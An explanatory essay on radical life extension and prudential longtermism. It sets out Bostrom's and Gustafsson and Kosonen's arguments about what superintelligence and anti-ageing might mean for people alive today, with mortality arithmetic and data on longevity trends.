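# Radical life extension and what AI puts at stake for people alive today

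## Background: existing people, future people and life expectancy

Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life to centuries or more. No treatment available today can do this. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field, might make it possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that such AI could find cures for all diseases and restore sick and elderly people to full youthful vigour. He doesn't define superintelligence precisely, because his argument doesn't depend on an exact threshold. These benefits depend on the AI being aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people intend. A superintelligence that pursued something else might kill everyone.

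An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. People who treat such risks as exceptionally important usually do so because of the number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives. This reason carries little weight for the many people who doubt that a life which never begins is a loss to anyone. Radical life extension bears on the dispute because it might give people who are already alive a very long future of their own. Bostrom raised this possibility in a 2003 paper, and the philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Petra Kosonen have since worked it out at length in *Prudential Longtermism*.

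### Impersonal and person-affecting views

Suppose you have $4,500 to give away. One charity would use it to save a child from malaria, and the child would live another 70 good years. Another works to prevent nuclear war, and your money would raise the chance that humanity survives the coming century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Suppose also that if humanity survives, the future will contain a hundred quadrillion (10¹⁷) good lives of about 70 years each. Multiplying the two numbers gives an expected gain of ten lives, or 700 years, where "expected" means the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. By this reckoning, the second donation does ten times as much good as the first.

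The philosopher Elliott Thornley opens *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* with this example because people respond to it so differently. The calculation works on an impersonal view, which also counts the value of lives that may or may not come into existence. The best-known impersonal view is total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. Someone who chooses the malaria charity may be relying instead on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. That choice makes an existing child better off, while almost all of the 700 years would go to people who don't exist and may never exist.

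Thornley traces most person-affecting views to two claims. The first, given above, is that nothing can be better without being better for some person. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing. The reasoning is that if existing were better for Ann, never existing would have been worse for her, but then there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for. Philosophers still dispute this argument. Together, the two claims imply that adding a happy person to the world does not in itself improve it. Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in the 1970s by saying he was in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people.

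Impersonal views lead most directly to longtermism, the view that the expected value of our acts depends mainly on their effects in the far future. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill take the far future to begin about a hundred years from now. Their argument rests on how many lives could follow. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number of future lives is 100 trillion (10¹⁴). Settling other star systems or creating conscious digital minds would make the number far larger. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴.

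With numbers like these, total utilitarianism can become very demanding. Thornley describes a case in which it would require the present generation to make its own lives barely worth living in exchange for a less than one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of a long and good future. A person-affecting view avoids that demand, but it has awkward implications of its own, which come from a fact about human reproduction.

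### Why the far future usually drops out

Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a few months later, the egg would have been different and they would have had a different child. Even a split-second delay would very probably have meant a different sperm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

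Even an act that has nothing to do with families can change who is born. A new tax or bus route changes when people get home and whom they meet, and so which children they have. Those children later affect the timing of other conceptions, and the differences spread. Hayden Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, takes it as obvious that any act with widespread and lasting effects leads to an almost entirely different population within several centuries.

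Suppose a government cuts carbon emissions for the sake of people living in 2400. If the policy works, those people will have good lives. But they won't be better off than they would have been without it, because without it they would never have existed, and other people would have lived in a hotter world instead. The same is true of nearly everything anyone might do for the distant future. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that if existing can't be better or worse for someone than not existing, we can make only people who already exist better off, and perhaps those who will exist very soon. If nobody alive today will still be alive in the far future, then we can't make anyone there better off, and longtermism fails.

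Many philosophers regard this as a reason to give up the person-affecting view. They think it matters whether the people of 2400 live well, even if they are different people in each case. Wilkinson strengthens the objection by comparing two outcomes. In the first, the present generation has great lives and a much larger number of future people have lives that are merely okay. In the second, the present generation has okay lives and everyone later has a great one. The second outcome can have more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality, but someone who rejects longtermism on person-affecting grounds still has to deny that it is better.

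Some person-affecting views soften this result:

- On an asymmetric view, happy lives that might never begin don't count, but miserable ones do. Preventing a terrible far future could then matter a great deal.
- On a "wide" view, you match up the people in one possible future with different people in another and compare how well each pair fares. Greaves and MacAskill note that such views tend to agree with total utilitarianism about an AI catastrophe that leaves a large population living badly.
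- On another kind of view, everyone who will exist whatever you choose counts, including people not yet born. Planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer would still be wrong if it killed people whose existence didn't depend on your planting it.

The strictest person-affecting view, which philosophers call presentism, counts only people who already exist. Bostrom adopts this view in his 2026 paper, and "person-affecting view" refers to it from here on unless stated otherwise. Presentism is a useful test for longtermism because it gives the least reason to care about the far future, which matters on this view only through the future lives of people alive now.

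### The ordinary stakes of extinction

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so it matters even if we ignore future generations. The news agency IPS (2026) put the world population at 8.3 billion in March 2026. Bostrom estimates that each person would lose about 40 years, which is the rounded difference between a global life expectancy of roughly 73 years and a median age of a little over 30. At 40 years each, 8.3 billion people would lose about 330 billion life-years.

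This subtraction underestimates remaining life, because people who have reached a given age have already survived the risk of dying younger. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a life expectancy at birth of 79.0 years, so subtraction would leave a 30-year-old with 49 years, but the correct figure is 50.3. An 80-year-old has 9.4 years left on average, while subtraction would give a negative number. Death rates may also continue to fall. The United Nations' *Our growing population* projects a global life expectancy of 77.4 years by 2054. The estimate of 330 billion is therefore, if anything, a little low, but it is good enough for comparing orders of magnitude.

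An earlier estimate, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018), was somewhat smaller. Lewis multiplied a population of 7.6 billion by 32.5 remaining years each to get 247 billion life-years. He then assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century and a project costing $1 billion a year that would reduce this risk by a hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%. Counting only existing people, the project saved a year of life for about $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. That is worse value than the best global health charities but better than much marginal healthcare spending in rich countries. If the risk were ten times higher and the project still removed a hundredth of it, each year of life would cost a tenth as much.

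Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley likewise argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis can support the case for preventing catastrophes without relying on longtermism. On both accounts, people who care only about those alive today have good reason to avoid extinction.

They don't yet have a reason to be longtermists. Nearly all of the 330 billion life-years fall within the next hundred years, and the impersonal estimate is more than 100 trillion times larger. Lewis mentioned that there could be further benefits if some survivors lived extremely long and happy lives, but he left them out of his sum. How much these benefits would add depends on how long a person could live without ageing.

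### Life expectancy without ageing

People's death rate (their yearly chance of dying) climbs as they age. Arias and colleagues report that in 2024 an American's chance of dying within a year was 0.071% at the 20th birthday, 0.127% at the 30th, 0.219% at the 40th and 0.390% at the 50th. Of those who reach 80, about a quarter die before 85. This climb is why hardly anyone lives past 100, even though a young adult is very unlikely to die in any given year.

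Now imagine that medicine stops the climb, so that your death rate stays the same for the rest of your life. You could still die in an accident or from an infection, but the chance would be no greater at 500 than at 25. Call the yearly chance of dying *p* and your life expectancy *L*. Count the current year as one year of life. With probability 1 − *p* you reach the end of it, and since your death rate hasn't changed, you then have the same life expectancy *L* all over again. So:

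*L* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*L*

Rearranging gives *pL* = 1, so *L* = 1/*p*, which means that life expectancy is one divided by the death rate. (Counting the year of death as a full year adds about six months, which makes no difference here.) Similarly, the chance of rolling a six with a die is one in six, and it takes six rolls on average to get one.

Bostrom applies this to healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries, whose death rate he puts at 0.05–0.08% a year. Using 0.07%, he gets a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Gustafsson and Kosonen use the 2019 rate for Americans aged 30, 0.13%, and get about 770 years. The chance of surviving a given number of years is the yearly chance of survival raised to the power of that number. At a death rate of 0.13%, the chance of living another 1,000 years is 0.9987 to the power of 1,000, or 27%.

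| | Death rate 0.07% | Death rate 0.13% |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | about 1,400 years | about 770 years |
| Half of people have died after | about 990 years | about 530 years |
| Chance of living another 100 years | 93% | 88% |
| Chance of living another 1,000 years | 50% | 27% |
| Chance of living another 10,000 years | 0.09% | 0.0002% |

Most people would die before reaching the average, because a minority with very long lives raise it. The average is also very sensitive to the death rate. American men aged 20 had a death rate of 0.103% in 2024, compared with 0.071% for both sexes together, and using the men's rate lowers the average from 1,400 years to about 970.

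Death rates from an ordinary year also leave out rare disasters. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that their figure of 770 years excludes wars, global catastrophes and existential risks, and they cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six. Spread evenly, that comes to about 0.18% a year, higher than either death rate in the table. If a danger of that size were fatal and never went away, it would cut a life expectancy of 1,400 years to about 400.

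A life expectancy of 1,400 years is 35 times the ordinary 40. If everyone now alive had it, the 330 billion life-years would become more than 11 trillion, most of them more than a century away. Judging whether medicine could ever hold death rates so low would require evidence about ageing and medical progress, which this arithmetic doesn't provide.

The first question is how large the stakes are for existing people, once you allow for the chance that none of this happens. The second is whether those stakes favour caution or speed in building superintelligence. Extinction would deprive living people of far more if they could otherwise expect to live for centuries, and that favours caution. But Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, and each year of waiting would mean that many people die before they could receive any benefits superintelligence might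 bring. The third question is which assumptions the argument depends on. Some are medical and others are philosophical, such as whether a person living a thousand years from now, with few of your memories, would be someone whose welfare you have reason to care about as your own.

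## The argument that existing people have a stake in the far future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), a paper about total utilitarianism, gives an early version of the argument near its end. Its main argument is that total utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly. Stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, so each year of delay in reaching them means losing an enormous number of possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do now is likely to delay space settlement by more than a few decades, while extinction would lose everything. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

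He then asked what follows if our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. In practice this means existing people, since our choices affect which other people come into existence. If nobody alive today will live to see the settlement of space, extinction costs each of them about 40 years. Bostrom put that loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important without overriding everything else. His case that they have far more at stake has three premises:

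1. There is at least a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement and the technology that comes with it.
2. The benefit to them would be astronomically large.
3. A chance of a benefit is worth the probability times the size of the benefit, so a 1% chance of an astronomically large benefit can still be worth an astronomical amount.

Bostrom defends the 1% figure mostly on the ground that technological forecasts are unreliable. Some technologists expected radical life extension within decades, and he thought that even a sceptic should hesitate to be more than 99% sure they were wrong. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a more specific argument. He wrote that a superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology we can already foresee, including the elimination of ageing, and he saw no good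 reason to treat the chance of one arriving within some living person's lifetime as negligible. But forecasters have also predicted many breakthroughs that never came, so their poor record is a reason not to be certain, but not a basis for choosing between 1% and 0.1%.

Bostrom admitted that the size of the benefit is also open to doubt. Bill Gates doesn't seem to be much happier than many people with far less money, so a share of a galaxy might not benefit anyone much. Bostrom answered that advanced technology could convert resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it isn't clear that those lose their value as people get more of them. He imagined people living for perhaps billions of subjective years, meaning years as the person experiences them.

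The argument depends on extremely long lives. A 1% chance of living 1,400 years adds only about 14 years to an ordinary expectation of 40, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one. A 1% chance of living a billion years adds 10 million years. If medicine only stops ageing, a 1% chance is too low to support Bostrom's conclusion.

If the premises hold, people who care only about those already alive want humanity to avoid catastrophe and living people to survive long enough to benefit. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives, *q* the chance that you get life extension if it does, and *L* the length of the life you would then have. Leaving aside the years you would have had anyway, your expected gain is about *s* × *q* × *L*. Raising either *s* or *q* by a tenth of its value increases that gain by the same amount, which is one way to make sense of Bostrom's claim that the two goals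 are equally important.

Gains of one percentage point work differently. Suppose *s* is 90%, *q* is 5% and *L* is 1,400 years. Adding a point to *q* gives you 12.6 more years, while adding a point to *s* gives you 0.7. If *q* were 90%, each would give you 12.6. So a point added to your chance of life extension, perhaps by speeding up technology, adds the same number of years however high that chance already is, while a point of safety adds more years the more likely you are to get life extension. *Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book about superintelligence, similarly says that people with a person-affecting view should be scared of existential risk again once society has a modest chance of greatly extending life.

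### Weak and strong prudential longtermism

Gustafsson and Kosonen make the argument more precise in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). They begin with one person's interests instead of everyone's. Prudential longtermism holds for you if our acts affect your expected well-being mainly in the far future. It could hold for a healthy 20-year-old but not for someone with a month to live.

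The claim has a weak and a strong form. On the weak form, the far future accounts for most of the effect on your expected well-being. On the strong form, it accounts for so much that you could often ignore the next hundred years. Gustafsson and Kosonen test both by counting expected years of life, with the far future starting 100 years from now. They count a technology as supporting the weak form if it gives you more expected years after that date than before it, and the strong form if it gives you at least 10,000 times as many, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Counting years assumes that a year in the far future would be about as good for you as a year now.

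Suppose anti-ageing treatment would hold your death rate at 0.13%, for a life expectancy of about 770 years. Adding up your chances of being alive at the end of each of the first hundred years gives 93.7 years. The other 675.5 years come later. Without the treatment you would have 50 years left, all of them in the next century. If *q* is the chance that the treatment works for you, you expect more years in the far future than in the near future when:

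675.5*q* > 93.7*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

The left side is your expected years after the first century. The right side is your expected years within it, with the first term for the case where the treatment works and the second for the case where it doesn't. Collecting the terms gives 631.8*q* > 50, so *q* must be greater than about 7.9%.

The threshold depends on the death rate, and falls to about 4% at a rate of 0.07%, the one behind the figure of 1,400 years. It also falls with age, because older people have fewer ordinary years to weigh against the long future. An 80-year-old with 9.4 years left would need a chance of only 1.6%, assuming that the treatment gave them the death rate of a 30-year-old. But an 80-year-old is also much less likely to be alive when such a treatment arrives. The threshold applies to the chance that the treatment works for you personally, so scientists have to invent it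 in time and you have to be able to get it. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention one researcher's warning that treatment might have to start very early in life, in which case it would come too late for today's adults.

This test compares years of life, while the definition is about what our acts affect. The two match for acts that decide whether you live at all. If you avoid a fatal crash tomorrow and your chance of life extension is above 8%, most of the expected years you save are more than a century away. The 8% threshold is irrelevant for acts that change the chance of life extension itself, because each percentage point added to *q* gives you about 6.8 more years in the far future and 0.4 in the near future, whether *q* starts at 1% or at 50%. But a decision about where to spend your summer holiday has nearly all its effect on you this year. Prudential longtermism is more plausible for the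 few choices that affect survival and medical progress than for everyday life.

The strong form is much harder to reach, because it requires you to expect 10,000 times as many years in the far future as in the near future. Even if anti-ageing is certain to work, a death rate of 0.13% a year gives you only about seven times as many. If you were sure to live through the next 100 years, you would need to expect another million after that. Life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, so your death rate could be at most about one in a million a year, some 1,300 times lower than 0.13%. If anti-ageing had only a 10% chance of working, the death rate after treatment would have to be lower still, around one in 5.5 million a year.

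Medicine alone is unlikely to lower anyone's death rate to one in a million a year. At that rate, the risk of dying from any cause is about one in 10,000 per century. Greaves and MacAskill, averaging two published estimates, put the chance that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next hundred years at about one in 22,000. That risk alone is nearly half of the one in 10,000, before counting ordinary accidents.

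Gustafsson and Kosonen find that cryonics, storing a dead person's brain or body at a very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later, has the same limit, because a revived person could still die in an accident that destroyed the brain. Together, cryonics and anti-ageing support at most the weak form, though they might keep people alive or preserved until a better method is available. The case for the strong form relies on uploading, and especially on making many copies of one person, which raises difficult questions about identity.

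Prudential longtermism is a claim about what is good for someone, so we need a moral theory to get from it to a claim about what we should do. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that several theories would lead to longtermism. If prudential longtermism holds for enough existing people, a utilitarian who counts only them becomes a longtermist. So does someone who puts family and friends first, if it holds for enough of them. So does someone who thinks we should minimise the strongest complaint anyone could have, because the people who lose the most are those who could have lived for centuries and didn't. These longtermists would fund life-extension research as well as work on existential risk. They would also accept more existential risk from AI than other longtermists do, since faster progress might produce treatments while they are still alive.

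### Are the stakes as vast as in ordinary longtermism?

Most of what is at stake for you can lie in the far future even if existing people together have less at stake than longtermists usually claim for humanity. Prudential longtermism is about how your later years compare with your earlier ones, not how existing people's years compare with those of everyone who might ever live.

If existing people each lived 1,400 years, they would have about 11.6 trillion life-years in total. Longtermists work with much larger numbers. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, and their most cautious is 10¹⁴. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* estimates about 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* starts with a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, then estimates that the part of the universe humanity could reach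 would support at least 10³⁴ life-years for biological humans, or 10⁵⁴ subjective life-years for minds running on computers.

The table converts lives into life-years at 70 years each. The last column divides each total by 8.3 billion to show how long every existing person would have to live to match it.

| | Total life-years | Years per existing person |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people, ordinary lives | 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 40 |
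| Existing people, without ageing | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1,400 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, most cautious estimate | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 840,000 |
| Bostrom, people on Earth only | 10¹⁸ | 120 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main estimate | 7 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Newberry | 7 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10²¹ |
| Bostrom, biological humans in space | 10³⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Bostrom, minds on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁴⁴ |

Even if ageing stopped, existing people's stakes would be about 600 times smaller than the most cautious longtermist estimate and trillions of times smaller than Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. If each existing person lived a billion subjective years, their combined stakes would exceed the total for people on Earth but would still be eight million times smaller than the main estimate.

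Living longer can't close the rest of the gap. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a civilisation spread across the stars might last about ten trillion years, until the stars stop shining. To match their main estimate, each of us would need 800 times as long. We would therefore have to fit many subjective years into each calendar year by running on fast computers, or live as many copies at once. We would also have to use for ourselves the energy and matter that longtermists imagine supporting new generations. Whether our stakes would then be equally large depends on Bostrom's question about diminishing returns. A trillion people with one share of resources each might get much more out of them than one person with a trillion shares.

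On a person-affecting view the totals don't have to match, because the lives of possible future people don't count. But the difference in size matters when the chance of success is tiny. The $4,500 donation that raises humanity's chance of survival by one in ten quadrillion was worth 700 years of life on the impersonal view. For someone who counts only existing people, and is certain that they will all live 1,400 years, it is worth about ten hours.

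Long lives also do little to favour preventing extinction over other ways of saving lives. If everyone can expect to live 1,400 years, so can the child whom the malaria charity saves. Both donations become more valuable by about the same factor, and preventing extinction is still worth 8.3 billion times as much as saving one person. Anything that improves life now without helping anyone survive, such as a better bus service, becomes less valuable by comparison. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that prudential longtermism makes it more pressing to avoid an early death, and this applies to deaths from malaria as much as to deaths in a global catastrophe.

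### Extinction risk over a long life

Suppose you know that you will live exactly 40 more years unless humanity goes extinct first, and that the chance of extinction is one in six every century. This risk shortens your life expectancy by about a year and a half, so you might well worry more about cancer.

The same extinction risk, about 0.18% a year, is much more serious for someone who doesn't age. Added to a 0.07% annual death rate from other causes, it cuts life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 395 and the chance of living another thousand years from 50% to 8%. Extinction would then be the most likely cause of death. Even if doctors cured every disease and engineers prevented every accident, life expectancy would still be only about 550 years. Halving the extinction risk, with the death rate from other causes still at 0.07%, would raise life expectancy from 395 years to about 630.

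A lasting risk also makes it harder for anti-ageing to support even weak prudential longtermism. Adding this risk to Gustafsson and Kosonen's death rate of 0.13% leaves fewer of your expected years in the far future and raises the threshold from 8% to about 25%.

The one-in-six figure is Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, and applying it to every later century is only an illustration. The estimate also covers some catastrophes that would ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. In 2013, Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, but noted that they rely heavily on subjective judgement.

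How long the danger lasts matters at least as much as its size. If it ended after a hundred years, your life expectancy would be about 1,175 years, so you would lose 16% of your expected future instead of 72%. An aligned superintelligence might end the danger. Bostrom suggests in his 2026 paper that it could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. People who hope to live for centuries therefore have personal reasons both to want superintelligence as protection against other dangers and to worry that it might kill them.

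### Why not wait and see?

You might think that none of this calls for action yet, because you will find out within your ordinary lifetime whether life extension works. If it does, you can start planning for the next thousand years then, and you will have lost very little by waiting. If it doesn't, you will be glad you didn't spend your 80 years preparing for another 900.

This is a good objection to most long-range personal planning. Nobody needs to plan a career or retirement centuries ahead. But you can only wait and see if you stay alive. Someone who dies five years before a treatment arrives can't change their plans afterwards, and neither can anyone after an extinction. Research that would bring the treatment forward by five years also has to be done before the treatment arrives. Gustafsson and Kosonen apply their argument to these choices.

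A critic could reply that it is misleading to call avoiding death and funding medical research longtermism, because we already do both and expect results within a hundred years. This objection has some force. Without this month's food, you would lose every later year of your life as well as this month, so in a sense most of the value of almost any meal lies in the distant future. If that is enough to make prudential longtermism true, it can be true without requiring you to do anything new.

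The argument has practical consequences when two aims compete. A government that thinks its citizens have a 20% chance of living to 1,400 should spend a different amount on ageing research, and accept different risks to get results sooner, than one that expects them to live to 80. But individual citizens can do little to change the date of a medical breakthrough or the risk of extinction, so the advice for them may just be to look after their health and perhaps consider cryonics.

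### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Multiplying probabilities by benefits can give absurd results. A one-in-a-trillion chance of living 10²⁰ years has an expected value of 100 million years. By that calculation, you should give up the rest of your ordinary life for it, although you would almost certainly get nothing in return. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism.

Weak prudential longtermism doesn't depend on such small chances. Many patients would agree to an unpleasant treatment with an 8% chance of success, and a gain of 1,400 or 770 years isn't astronomical. The objection is much more serious for the strong form, which needs an enormous payoff to make up for both uncertain technology and philosophical uncertainty about who would survive as an upload. Greaves and MacAskill have a similar worry about their own argument, so they include lower estimates of the future population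 to avoid resting the case for longtermism entirely on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios.

Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that people who depart from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, are vulnerable to money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which you are willing to make, that is certain to leave you worse off. If ignoring small probabilities exposes you to such losses, perhaps you shouldn't ignore them.

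But you can avoid fanaticism without giving up expected utility theory. The theory requires you to weight the value of each outcome by its probability, but it doesn't specify how much value an extra year adds. Suppose you think that no life, however long, could be more than 100 times as good for you as an ordinary one. Then no one-in-a-trillion chance of a longer life is worth giving up your ordinary one, and you still can't be money-pumped. You could accept the weak form, because your next thousand years might be worth many ordinary lifetimes, but you would have to reject the strong form, at least if it means that your far future is worth 10,000 times as much as the next century. So to defend the strong form, Gustafsson and Kosonen must also claim that the value of extra life has no such limit.

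### The prudential doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which is controversial, starts from the assumption that you are a random sample from all the people who will ever live. Being born this early would be a remarkable coincidence if humanity went on to settle the galaxy, because nearly everyone would live long after you, but not if humanity died out soon. According to the argument, you should therefore think early extinction more likely than you did before.

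Gustafsson and Kosonen describe a version of this for a single life, in which the present moment counts as a random sample from all the moments you will ever experience. In a life of 80 years, one moment in 80 falls in the year after your 30th birthday. In a life of 1,400 years, only one in 1,400 does. Finding that you are 30 is therefore 17.5 times as likely if you will live to 80 as it is if you will live to 1,400. If you started with an 8% chance of living to 1,400, it would fall to about 0.5%.

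If this reasoning works, it greatly weakens prudential longtermism, because the penalty grows in proportion to the length of the life. A billion-year life gets a penalty of 12.5 million, compared with 17.5 for a 1,400-year life. If the initial probability is still 8%, the long life adds about seven years to your life expectancy whether it would last 1,400 years or a billion.

Bostrom had already objected to an argument of this kind. He said you should sample from everyone's moments, not just your own. A long life contains more moments, so you are more likely to find yourself in one, and this cancels the penalty for being early. Gustafsson and Kosonen answer that his solution assumes we already know the average lifespan, which is what is in doubt when we ask whether life extension will work.

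A common defence against the original doomsday argument doesn't help when applied to a single life either. The defence is that your own existence is evidence that many people exist, so the equivalent would be that having an experience is evidence that many experiences exist. But many short lives can contain as many experiences as a few long ones.

Gustafsson and Kosonen do not take the problem further. Another response is to deny that your age is random. Someone born in 1996 turns 30 in 2026 whether or not doctors learn to stop ageing in 2060, so being 30 in 2026 gives them no evidence about whether doctors will. To get a different answer, you have to suppose that they could instead have found themselves aged 900, in a year that hasn't happened yet.

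## Mortality data, ageing research and forecasts of AI medicine

Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that an 8% chance of anti-ageing treatment working for you is enough to put most of your expected years more than a century away. Death records, animal experiments, clinical trials and forecasts provide only indirect evidence about that chance.

### How the risk of death rises with age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that adult death rates grow by roughly the same percentage with each year of age. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* gives the usual modern figure, a doubling about every eight years. Death rates in mice, rats and fruit flies grow in the same way over their much shorter lives.

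If *m* is the death rate at age *x*, Gompertz's formula is:

*m* = *a* × e^(*bx*)

*a* sets the starting level, *b* sets how fast the rate climbs, and e is about 2.718. For American men in 2010–2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* estimates *a* at 0.000058 and *b* at 0.085. With these values, a man's death rate rises by about 9% with each year of age and doubles every 8.2 years. It is 0.17% at 40, 0.95% at 60, 5.2% at 80 and more than 25% at 100.

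The formula works best from about age 40. Younger men die more often than it predicts, largely from accidents and other external causes. After 80, many records show the rise in death rates slowing, though researchers dispute how much of this is real and how much comes from bad data. Kirkwood (2015) notes in *Deciphering death* that scientists no longer treat the formula as a fundamental law, because they have found different patterns in other species and in extreme old age.

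Because the death rate rises exponentially with age, even enormous medical progress adds few years unless it slows that rise. Halving the death rate at every age would give each man the death rate of someone about eight years younger, so he would live about eight years longer. Cutting the rate by 90% would add about 27 years, and cutting it by 99% would add about 54.

Reaching the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes would require treatment that stops death rates from rising with age. An 80-year-old man's death rate would have to fall to about 1/75 of its current level and stay there. His heart, brain, bones and immune system would have to hold up as well as a 20-year-old's. Doctors would also have to treat every kind of fatal damage. If the death rate from a single process that now causes 1% of deaths kept doubling every eight years, that process alone would limit most people to about 54 extra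 years.

Medicine has not yet made death rates rise less steeply with age. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) compared United Nations life tables for 251 countries and regions from 1980 to 2020. Where young adults die less often, death rates rise more steeply with age, so the rates for different populations eventually meet. In industrialised countries with good records, they meet between ages 95 and 100. Researchers found the same meeting point more than 30 years ago, although death rates at younger ages have fallen a great deal since then.

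Still, a flat curve is biologically possible. According to *Natural killer cell-based senotherapy*, naked mole-rats and turtles don't show the usual rise in death risk with age, which shows that an animal's body can maintain itself without declining as ours does. But these animals evolved that ability, and giving it to a human adult who has already aged for 50 years is a different problem.

### Do life expectancy trends show a limit?

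For most of the twentieth century, life expectancy in rich countries rose by about three years per decade. Demographers sometimes use "radical life extension" to mean a continuation of this trend, which is much more modest than living for centuries.

S. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher, predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was highly unlikely to go above 85. He and his colleagues tested the prediction in *Nature Aging* in 2024, using deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, plus Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, they found that gains had slowed almost everywhere. South Korea and Hong Kong were the exceptions, probably because their large improvements came late. In Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 are expected to reach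 100, compared with 3.1% of girls and 1.3% of boys in the United States.

Olshansky's team also calculated that if the old pace of improvement had continued, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150. Olshansky told Scientific American he hoped readers would decide for themselves that this was ridiculous.

Life expectancy in a given year is the average lifespan people would have if that year's death rates applied throughout their lives. A temporary crisis can therefore lower it without much changing how long people born that year will live. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) avoids this problem by following cohorts, which are groups of people born in the same year. It uses six methods to forecast future deaths and estimates the average lifespan of people born in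 each year from 1939 to 2000 in 23 rich countries.

Average lifespan in the country with the highest life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Forecasts from six forecasting methods instead put the gain at 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37–52%, with no cohort born up to 2000 reaching an average of 100.

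More than half of the slowdown comes from smaller improvements in survival before the age of five. Earlier generations gained many years because far fewer children died, and rich countries now have few child deaths left to prevent. This part of the slowdown has already happened, so it doesn't depend on the forecasts. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the pace of future improvement at all ages, the gain per cohort in Switzerland rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years, still well below the 0.52 years gained per cohort in the earlier period.

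Some of the forecasting methods have underestimated life expectancy in the past. When the team tested them on people born between 1919 and 1938, most of whose deaths are now on record, one popular method's forecasts were too low by an average of 2.4 years. That error is 79% as large as the shortfall from the old trend that the method now predicts for the next 20 cohorts. For the most accurate method, the figure was 13%. Underestimation might therefore explain much of the predicted slowdown for some methods, but it doesn't explain all of it for any of the five the team could test.

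There is also evidence that the regions with the highest life expectancy haven't reached a limit. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers 450 regions in 13 Western European countries. In the tenth of regions with the lowest life expectancy, men's yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 days in the 2010s. In the top tenth, it fell only from 90 days to 77. Women's yearly gain fell from 94 days to 39 in the bottom tenth and from 60 to 44 in the top tenth. The overall slowdown coincided with worse death rates at ages 55 to 74, especially in Germany and France. Death rates at those ages are lower elsewhere, so biology can't be the whole explanation.

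This dispute matters a lot for pensions, but much less for radical life extension. The optimists' best trend comes from Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, who found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by three months a year for 160 years. At that pace, life expectancy would take 260 years to rise from 85 to 150. Neither side's trend gives people alive today a realistic chance of living for centuries.

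### What a trend can show about a new technology

Death records show that ordinary medical progress won't be enough for radical life extension. Olshansky compares treating the diseases of old age to a game of Whac-a-Mole in which more moles come up, and faster, the longer people live. Past gains in life expectancy don't justify expecting to live to 1,000.

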